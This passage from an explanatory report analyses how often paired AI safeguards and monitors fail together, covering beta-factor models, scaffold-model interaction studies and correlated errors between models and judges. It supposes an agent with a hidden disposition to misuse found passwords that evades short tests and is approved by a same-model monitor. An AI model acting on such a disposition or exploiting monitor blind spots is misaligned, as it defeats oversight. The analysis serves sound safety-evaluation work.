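The same formula applies to difficulty and to ignorance, but the two have different consequences. Suppose a company's analysis of two safeguards includes the figures 2% and 18%. These could be the miss rates on two equally common kinds of command, or two equally likely guesses at a single miss rate that applies to both safeguards and every command.

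| | Commands differ in difficulty | Nobody knows the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 2% and 18% | Rates for two kinds of command | Two guesses at one rate |
| Prediction from squaring the average | 1% | 1% |
| Average probability that both miss | 1.64% | 1.64% |
| Missed by both, per 10,000 harmful commands | About 164 | About 4 or about 324 |
| Effect of measuring the miss rates exactly | Still 1.64% | Either 0.04% or 3.24% |

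This is the earlier distinction between joint failure and shared ignorance. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe it as one between uncertainty "in the world" and uncertainty "about the world".

The difference affects what the company should do next. Suppose it could buy two unrelated safeguards that are known to miss 12% each and 1.44% together. If commands differ in difficulty, the unrelated pair is safer, and further testing will not change that. If nobody knows the miss rate, the unrelated pair is safer on average, but there is an even chance that the original pair is much safer, and a test could show whether it is.

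### The beta factor

Nobody can measure θ(x) for every possible input, so engineers often use a cruder model with one extra number. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, divides the failures of a component into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component in its group. If a component fails with probability Q and a share β of its failures have a common cause, the whole group fails together with probability

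P(all fail) ≈ β × Q.

For the two safeguards in the first table, Q is 10% and β would have to be 0.325 to give the correct 3.25%.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, lists the model's assumptions that a common cause makes every component in the group fail and that cases in which several components fail independently can be neglected. The second assumption is reasonable for valves that fail once in a thousand demands, since two independent failures would coincide only once in a million. It is a poor assumption for monitors that each miss 10% of harmful commands. With β at 5%, the formula β × Q gives 0.5%, half the 1% that two fully independent monitors would both miss. Adding the independent failures back, as (1 − β)² × Q², raises the result to 1.4%.

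Under the beta-factor model, adding a third safeguard also makes no difference, because any common cause defeats all of them. In the example with easy and hard commands, a third safeguard like the other two would reduce the share that gets through from 3.25% to about 1.7%. The beta-factor model would still give 3.25%, and assuming independence would give 0.1%. More elaborate models have separate parameters for failures of two, three or more components, which take more data to estimate.

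Deciding which components belong in one group is also difficult. The NRC explains that analysts usually group only redundant components within one system, because the available data come in that form. They generally leave out similar components in different systems, partly because the groups would become very large. An agent and a monitor on the same weights are similar components with different jobs, so an analyst who followed the usual nuclear practice could overlook the dependence that matters in the same-model option.

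The company would also have to estimate β. A value from one pair of safeguards may not apply to another pair, or to the same pair once attackers change their methods.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might give some probability to it having no design faults.

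Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand would make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, so a failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
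3. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

No covariance appears, because B is either perfect on all demands or imperfect, whichever demand arrives.

In practice, the assessors do not know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and lose some confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby propose setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, which gives a bound of roughly C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' own probabilities. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If P_A is 1 in 10,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, their product is 1 in a million, so common faults account for almost all of the bound.

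A simple rule that cuts the sandbox off from the network might be perfect, but a monitor that judges code can't plausibly be. If the company is 95% confident that the rule has no gaps, and a monitor misses 10% of attempts to send data out, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most 10% × 5% = 0.5%, before adding anything for common faults. This bound applies only to harm that needs the network, because the rule doesn't stop the agent from deleting files inside the project.

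The third step of the argument is also less secure for an AI agent than for a reactor. A flaw in a reactor's secondary system does not change the demands the reactor produces, but an agent that discovers a gap in the network rule may start issuing different commands, and the monitor may miss far more than 10% of those. The company can then rely only on the weaker bound of 5%, the probability that the rule has a gap.

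### A disposition that nobody has detected

So far the agent's harmful commands have been fixed, and only the safeguards' response has varied. A hidden disposition can change both the commands and the response at once. Suppose the agent may be disposed to use any password it finds, and the company is choosing between the same-model monitor and the outside monitor.

| | Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | Same-model monitor misses | Outside monitor misses | Same-model monitor lets through | Outside monitor lets through |
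|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disposition | 10 | 5% | 15% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Disposition | 50 | 90% | 20% | 45 | 10 |

The same-model monitor reads code better, so it misses fewer harmful actions if the model has no hidden disposition. If the model has one, the weights that lead the agent to treat the password as acceptable to use may also lead the monitor to approve.

Let *q* be the probability that the model has the disposition. The same-model monitor lets through fewer harmful actions on average if

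0.5(1 − q) + 45q < 1.5(1 − q) + 10q,

which simplifies to 36q < 1. It is the better choice only if *q* is below 1/36, or about 2.8%. Choosing it saves one harmful action per 10,000 tasks if there is no disposition and costs 35 if there is, so the company needs odds of better than 35 to 1 against the disposition.

The higher rate of harmful actions would not reverse the ranking by itself, because it multiplies both risks. But if the rate stayed at 10 and the monitors missed 90% and 20% of harmful actions, they would let through 9 and 2. That would reverse the ranking, with a threshold for *q* of 1/8. The higher rate lowers the threshold to 1/36 because it gives the bad case more weight. If each harmful action under the disposition also did ten times as much damage, the threshold would fall to 1/351.

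Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to an agent and its monitor, with the disposition in place of a difficult input. The average rate of harmful actions that the monitor misses equals the agent's average rate of harmful actions multiplied by the monitor's average miss rate, plus the covariance of those two rates. Suppose *q* is 5%. The agent takes 12 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks on average, and the average miss rates are 9.25% for the same-model monitor and 15.25% for the outside monitor.

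| | Average rate × average miss rate | Covariance | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model monitor | 1.11 | 1.615 | 2.725 |
| Outside monitor | 1.83 | 0.095 | 1.925 |

An analyst who multiplied the averages would choose the same-model monitor, although it lets through about 40% more than the other monitor. Someone who asked only which monitor is probably safer would make the same choice, because the same-model monitor has a 95% chance of being safer.

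If estimates of *q* from the company's experts range from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, so the company cannot rank the monitors from them alone.

### Why more of the same tests cannot settle it

Suppose the disposition shows only after several hours of work, and no test session lasts longer than one hour. The company runs 10,000 sessions, records about ten harmful actions, and finds no sign of the disposition.

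Bayes' rule gives the effect of these results on the company's beliefs:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(results if disposition) / P(results if no disposition).

In one-hour sessions, a model with the disposition behaves just like a model without it, so the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. If *q* was 5% before the tests, it is still 5% afterwards, and ten million more sessions of the same length would not change it.

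Those sessions do improve the estimates of 10 harmful actions and miss rates of 5% and 15% for a model without the disposition. The company may become very sure that, under test conditions, the same-model monitor misses a third as many harmful actions as the outside monitor. That is the right basis for choosing only if the model has no such disposition, because a model with one does most of its harm outside test conditions.

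Reliability engineers face the same restriction. Littlewood and colleagues point out that test data can predict reliability only if the test cases statistically represent those met in use. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support claims of failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, if each case is exactly as likely in the test as in operation. A company that doesn't know what triggers a disposition can't easily tell whether its tests meet that condition.

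If a test can elicit the disposition, a clean result is evidence against it. To bring *q* from 5% to below 1/36, the company needs clean results from tests that would have had at least a 46% chance of exposing the disposition if it existed. Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that none of its tests create the right conditions. Its tests then have at most a 40% chance of exposing the disposition, and even an unlimited number of clean results would only lower *q* to about 3.1%, which is still above the threshold. Testing under different conditions, such as in day-long sessions, would help more than repeating the same tests.

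The company could also run both monitors and block any command that either one flags. If adding a monitor does not change what the agent does, the pair misses no more harmful actions than the better monitor would alone, however much their misses overlap. The pair lets through at most 0.5 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks without the disposition and at most 10 with it. It is therefore at least as safe as either monitor alone for any value of *q*.

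Adding a second monitor can also increase false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby note that when either of two channels can trigger a shutdown, the system misses fewer necessary shutdowns but may shut down more often when it shouldn't. If each monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%, and customers annoyed by the interruptions may switch the monitors off.

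## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

A company choosing between two scaffolds for its coding agent could test the agent in both. If its own tests are few or short, it might also want to rely on published results for other models. Crossed experiments, in which researchers run several models in each of several scaffolds, help show when relying on those results is reasonable.

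Each model in a crossed experiment represents one possible value of the quantity the company doesn't know. Suppose one model takes a harmful action in 10% of tasks in scaffold A and 6% in scaffold B, while another does so in 30% and 26%. Scaffold B lowers the rate by 4 points for both models, so it may well do the same for a third model whose rate nobody knows. If the second model's rate in scaffold B were 33% instead, scaffold B would lower the first model's rate by 4 points and raise the second's by 3. The interaction, which is the gap between the two effects, would be 7 points, and the company could not tell which scaffold would give its own model the lower rate.

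An experiment with only one model cannot show whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9%, on the same day, in a scaffold that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The second scaffold raised this model's score by 37 points. Another developer's model might gain as much or hardly anything, since OpenAI presumably designed the features for its own models.

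Most crossed experiments measure task success rather than harm, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety. Two models also differ in many ways at once, and those differences may be larger than the company's uncertainty about its one model.

### Main effects, interactions and reliability

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated these effects with generalizability theory, a method that Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for finding out which testing conditions make scores vary. They analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They count the same weights at two reasoning-effort settings as two models.)

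For each of the nine benchmarks, they fitted the equation

log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The single terms are main effects. A scaffold's main effect is how much it helps or hinders every model. The crosses stand for interactions, not multiplication. The model × scaffold term is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular scaffold than the two main effects predict.

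When two models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, the average, the task term, the scaffold term and the task × scaffold term are identical for both, so they cancel when one model's equation is subtracted from the other's. The model term and the two interactions that involve the model remain. Averaging over more tasks shrinks the task × model term, because it varies from task to task. The model × scaffold term is the same on every task, so it shrinks only with averaging over more scaffolds.

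Hardy and colleagues turn this into a measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Writing V for the variance of a term,

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/tasks + V(model × scaffold)/scaffolds + V(rest)/(tasks × scaffolds)].

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the variance from lasting differences between the models equals the variance from errors that can change their ranking. Reliability excludes V(scaffold) because a scaffold that shifts every model's score equally does not change their ranking.

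Adding more tasks may barely improve reliability. For example, if the first three variances in the formula are each 1 and V(rest) is 3.3 (invented values), the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

The nine real benchmarks show much the same pattern. The reliability of their model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, had the lowest reliability, and unlimited tasks would have raised it from 0.148 to 0.153.

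When the same scores were used to rank fixed configurations, meaning particular pairs of model and scaffold, the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. This ranking measures how well each model performs with its scaffold, so V(scaffold) and V(model × scaffold) count as signal. Only variation between tasks and the remaining noise count as error, and adding tasks reduces both.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. We can be fairly confident that the scaffold changes model rankings much more on some benchmarks than on others, but less confident about the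 size of the effect on any one benchmark.

The company wants to rank scaffolds, and the model is the unknown. Comparing two scaffolds on one model cancels that model's main effect, however large or uncertain it is, but leaves the model × scaffold term. If the company tests its own agent in both scaffolds, that term is part of the answer it wants. If it relies on results from other models instead, the term is an error that only results from more models will average out.

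Two scaffolds with the same total score can also fail on different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, although neither clearly mattered more for overall performance. Two scaffolds for a coding agent might allow the same number of harmful actions but different ones, which matters if some are much worse than others.

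### Six models on safety benchmarks

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models under each of four conditions on safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

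In the baseline, the model answered the question in a single call. In ReAct, a common agent loop, it alternated between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic condition, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer, which the model could then revise once. In map-reduce, the model divided the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call, which was also given the original question, combined the results.

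Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras judged ReAct and the critic equivalent to direct calls, within a 2-point margin set in advance.

The interval of 6.4 to 8.1 points describes the average fall over these six models, so it is not a forecast for a company using a seventh. The individual changes in map-reduce were −15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6, −15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, −6.9 for GPT-5.2, −6.1 for Mistral Large 2, +0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and +0.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. If the six were a random sample of models, the usual 95% prediction interval for one more would run from about −27 to +13 points, which includes zero. Scoring more answers from the same six models would barely narrow that interval.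 It is only a rough guide, because the six are hardly a random sample and Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy.

The models' scores on the sycophancy questions moved in opposite directions. Each question applies social pressure to endorse an opinion, and the score is the percentage of answers that don't endorse it.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce | ReAct | Critic |
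|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 47.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 41.6 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 | 34.1 | 36.0 |

The ranking reverses on these questions, with direct calls much better than map-reduce for Opus and much worse for Llama 4. The choice matters more for these two models than for any of the others, but someone who saw only the pooled change of 0.4 points would conclude that it hardly matters.

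Map-reduce also made the models more alike. The gap between the best and worst scores was 38 points with direct calls and 16 points with map-reduce. The scaffold seems to replace part of each model's own tendency with something that depends less on the model, which violates the condition that both configurations respond equally to the unknown. The direct-call score does not fully predict the change, though, since GPT-5.2 started well above average and still improved slightly.

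Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and therefore recommends an independent replication. When Opus is excluded, a statistical test still firmly rejects the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all the models equally.

### How much of the effect was question format

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice benchmarks, but map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options to the calls that answer sub-questions. Gringras recorded the inputs to a sample of map-reduce calls. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that divides the question, but in at most five inputs at any of the three sub-question positions. The sub-question calls therefore dealt with open questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice.

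In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The open form raised the measured score by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. It lowered the score by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test used as a control. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones, so these gaps reflect both the format and the scoring method. They also varied by model. On sycophancy, the open form raised the score of Opus by 32.9 points and that of GPT-5.2 by only 2.9, so GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice form and Opus in the open form.

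The same experiment included a scaffold that gave the whole question to three calls and combined their answers. It produced as many safe or correct multiple-choice answers as direct calls, 772 out of 1,100, and nearly as many open-ended ones, 837 compared with 843. Using several calls does not seem to cause much of the damage if each call sees the whole question.

Gringras then repaired map-reduce by adding the answer options to every sub-question, and tested it on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus gave 189 safe answers with direct calls, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the repaired version, which recovered 91% of the loss. The recovery varied by model, at 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4, whose loss was smaller. Missing options therefore probably account for much of the fall on these two benchmarks. However, the repair also changed the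 instructions in each call, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the missing options.

The repair did not cover sycophancy, where the reversal still has no tested explanation. Gringras found one possible clue in the sub-questions the models wrote. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for 50% of the questions, compared with 26% for Llama 4. Answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when the sub-questions included such a mention and 60% of the time when they didn't. If a model copies the source of the social pressure into its sub-questions, map-reduce may not relieve that pressure. But this was an exploratory search after the results were in, and it can't show that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

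A lost answer option is relevant to safety, even if it is a fault in the test, because a deployed scaffold can lose information in the same way. If a coding agent splits up the request "clear out this folder but keep the invoices", the call that deletes the files may never receive the instruction to keep the invoices.

A more serious problem is that the benchmarks are only proxies for safety. Picking an unbiased answer in a quiz is very different from leaving a customer's database alone, and "safe" means something different on each benchmark. On XSTest and OR-Bench, for example, refusing a harmless request counts as unsafe. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and concluded that deployment decisions should not be based on such a score. These results are good evidence that a scaffold's effect on safety scores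 can depend on the model, but the company can't use them to determine which scaffold would make its agent delete fewer files.

### Crossed comparisons on agent tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct; a design with a planner, an actor and a rater; and a design that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions.

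The largest difference the scaffold made to one model's accuracy was 28 points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. These scores exclude attempts disrupted by a technical fault on the provider's side. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The scaffold's effect differed significantly between models under both ways of counting.

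On the harder questions, again excluding the spoiled attempts, the planner, actor and rater beat ReAct by 28 points with Opus, 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 2 with GPT-5.5. The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it varies by model, but the best estimate favours the same scaffold for all five, so these results give no clear reason to use ReAct with any of them.

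Results on the easier questions were a less consistent guide to choosing a scaffold. The scaffold that plans everything first scored 84.9% with GPT-5.5, among the best results at that level, but only 22.6% with Haiku, which did clearly better in both other scaffolds. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. But on the harder questions Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most, so the company can't assume that the choice of scaffold matters less with a stronger model.

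ReAct had no text editor and used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it don't separate the effect of the loop's design from the effect of the tools. This matters little to a buyer who must take each scaffold with its tools, but it matters to a developer who wants to know which part to copy.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for crossed data in the public results of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable model label. From these, they assembled 20 connected combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and fitted an additive equation in which each score is an average plus a scaffold effect plus a model effect. The equation accounted for 98.9% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.989).

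The R² of 0.989 is weaker evidence that scaffold effects carry over from one model to another than it looks, because the equation has 16 free parameters (one average, nine scaffold effects and six model effects) to fit 20 scores. Random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowers 0.989 to about 0.95, which is still high, but only four degrees of freedom remain for detecting an interaction between scaffold and model.

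Liu and colleagues tested directly for interactions between scaffold and model by comparing pairs of scaffolds that had each run the same two models. Six of the nine tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. EPAM's AI/Run scaffold solved 95 more issues than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. It beat the Agentless scaffold with one model but trailed it with another, and the two effects differed by 75.5 issues, or 15 percentage points. Its order relative to AutoCodeRover also reversed between models.

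Both reversals are weaker evidence because they involve the EPAM scaffold, whose results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied between submissions. Three submissions on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Liu and colleagues averaged repeated submissions, but their tests account only for chance in the selection of issues, not for changes to the scaffold between dates or luck in a single run. The teams also chose which scaffolds and models to combine, and may have tuned each scaffold to its model. Such tuning would create an interaction between scaffold and model that other teams might not see.

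Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer service simulation. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and finished last in another. Changing the scaffold moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267, but each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the largest shift is equivalent to four tasks. None of the statistical tests was significant. Zhang and colleagues treat the results as estimates, and the results alone are weak evidence that the models' ranking depends on the scaffold.

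### Why both kinds of result can be correct

An additive equation can fit almost perfectly and still recommend the wrong scaffold. Consider these invented success rates:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 24% |
| Stronger model | 84% | 80% |

In the additive fit, the two models have means of 22% and 82%, the scaffolds do not differ on average, and the fit accounts for 99.6% of the variance. Nearly all the variance comes from the gap between the models, but that gap is irrelevant to someone who already has a model and is choosing a scaffold for it, and the best scaffold is different for each model.

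How much variance a study attributes to models or scaffolds depends heavily on which ones it includes. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, and the models' estimated reasoning ability for 41.4%. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were simple loops that passed tool calls and their results back and forth. A wider range of scaffolds or a narrower range of models could have changed these proportions considerably.

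Averaging over models also hides interactions between scaffold and model. Gringras attributes only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores to the scaffold, even though one scaffold in the same data moved two models' scores by 17 and 19 points. The 0.5% figure is a main effect, which is averaged over models, so opposite effects cancel.

Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure success. Adding 1 to the log-odds of success turns 50% into 73% but 95% into only 98%. A scaffold that adds the same amount to every model's log-odds therefore seems to help weaker models more when the gain is measured in percentage points. Liu and colleagues counted solved issues, so the choice of scale could explain some of their milder interactions. It can't explain their reversals, or the interactions in the studies by Gringras and Starace, who both tested for them in log-odds.

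The type of scaffold probably matters too. In Gringras's experiment, ReAct and the critic let the model see the whole question, and neither changed any model's overall safety score by more than 4 points. Map-reduce removed information and changed two scores by more than 15 points. The original scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' data-collection benchmark intervened even more. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself, and seven models produced byte-identical submissions. When the models had to do this work themselves, their accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

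If this pattern holds more widely, a company can use results from other models with some confidence when two scaffolds show the model the same information and leave it the same decisions. It should expect interactions between scaffold and model when one scaffold hides information or makes decisions for the model. Some of these interactions are welcome. For example, if a scaffold never lets the model choose whether to delete a file, uncertainty about that choice doesn't affect the scaffold's own risk. As with vetted access, though, the uncertainty remains in a comparison with a scaffold that does allow the choice.

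### What pairing on the same tasks removes

All of these comparisons are more precise because the configurations attempt the same tasks. Suppose the company runs its agent on the same 500 test tasks in each of two scaffolds. The agent takes a harmful action on 50 tasks in scaffold A and on 36 in scaffold B, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. If the two scaffolds had received separate random sets of tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

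Now suppose the tasks were the same, and the agent did harm on 30 of them in both scaffolds and on 444 in neither. Only the other 26 tasks distinguish the scaffolds. A alone led to harm on 20 of them, and B alone on 6. If the scaffolds were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred times. McNemar's test calculates this probability. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point.

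Pairing, or testing every configuration on the same tasks, removes the luck of which tasks each one received. In Hardy and colleagues' equation, this luck is the task term, which cancels when the scaffolds share their tasks. Starace used the same idea to calculate intervals for the gaps between scaffolds, drawing one random set of questions and applying it to all three.

A large test may contain little information about which of two entries is better. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 issues, and Liu and colleagues found that their results differed on only 36. Discarding issues that every entry solves or none does makes the gaps in score look larger but adds no evidence. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty entries on the 209 most informative issues, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Paired tests still could not separate any entry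 from its neighbour, because the discarded issues had never affected these tests.

Pairing does not remove the randomness of individual runs or the task × scaffold interaction. Only repeated attempts at each task average out the randomness, but the interaction's effect on the comparison shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

Ignorance about behaviour outside the test does not shrink at all. The difference that matters to customers is

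difference in use = difference on the test tasks + (difference in use − difference on the test tasks).

Pairing and extra tasks make only the first part more precise. Suppose, as before, that no test session lasts longer than an hour but a fifth of customers' sessions do. Scaffold B might summarise the record of a long session and lose the user's instruction to stay away from the production database. Some models that researchers deliberately trained also behave well in chat but badly as agents, so the gap between test and use can be large.

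Scaffold B is 2.8 points safer in short sessions, which make up four-fifths of the total, so it is safer overall as long as it is less than 11.2 points worse in long sessions (0.8 × 2.8 / 0.2). A few dozen long sessions in each scaffold would begin to show whether a disadvantage that large is plausible.

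## Studies of monitors that share a model or its errors

The outside monitor in the opening example is worse at reading code than the same-model monitor, but the company might still choose it in the hope that its mistakes differ from the agent's. Several research groups have measured how much language models' mistakes overlap, both between models from different developers and between two uses of one model.

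### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the study counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

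On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3% and the chance rate was 12.7%. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance on both leaderboards.

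Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models with nothing in common may still choose the same one. The averages therefore don't separate the effect of what the models have in common from the effect of tempting options.

Differences between pairs of models are more useful for choosing a monitor. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the features of two models to predict their agreement on errors.

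| Feature of the pair | Change on Hugging Face | Change on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, agreement on errors depended much more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies tended to agree on errors more than two average models from the same company. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A buyer can't always tell from the developers' names whether two models are really different.

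The leaderboard's 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The share of an agent's errors that a checker misses also depends on how often the checker is wrong on the same questions. Suppose an agent gets 30 questions wrong, and a checker from another developer solves each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If the checker gets 15 of the 30 wrong, and 60% of those errors match the agent's, it approves 9 wrong answers. A monitor that can only allow or block a command misses a harmful one only by allowing it, so for the coding agent the company needs to know how often the monitor errs where the agent does, rather than how often their wrong answers match.

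### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree exactly that often, and a negative value means they agree less often.

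Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. For two models that are right only half the time, chance agreement is 33.3%, and 80% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.70. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so two models that split 51% to 49% between the same two options, but favor different ones, don't count as disagreeing completely.

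Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve better scores. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

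Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern and explained how it arises. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

This could spoil the company's test of its two monitors. A company short of human reviewers may use the agent's own model to label which test commands are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 commands are harmful. The same-model monitor misses 20 of them, and the outside monitor misses 15, including 5 of the same 20. If the labelling model also marks those 20 as harmless, only 80 harmful commands remain in the test. The same-model monitor then appears to miss none, and the outside monitor appears to miss 10 of the 80, or 12.5%, so the company would choose the worse monitor. The labelling errors don't cancel, even though both monitors are tested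 against the same labels, because they hide all 20 of the same-model monitor's misses but only 5 of the outside monitor's 15.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them. The trend is a correlation, measured on multiple-choice questions with models from early 2025 or before. To show that similarity harms oversight, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Goel and colleagues call this an open problem.

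### What a different base model still buys

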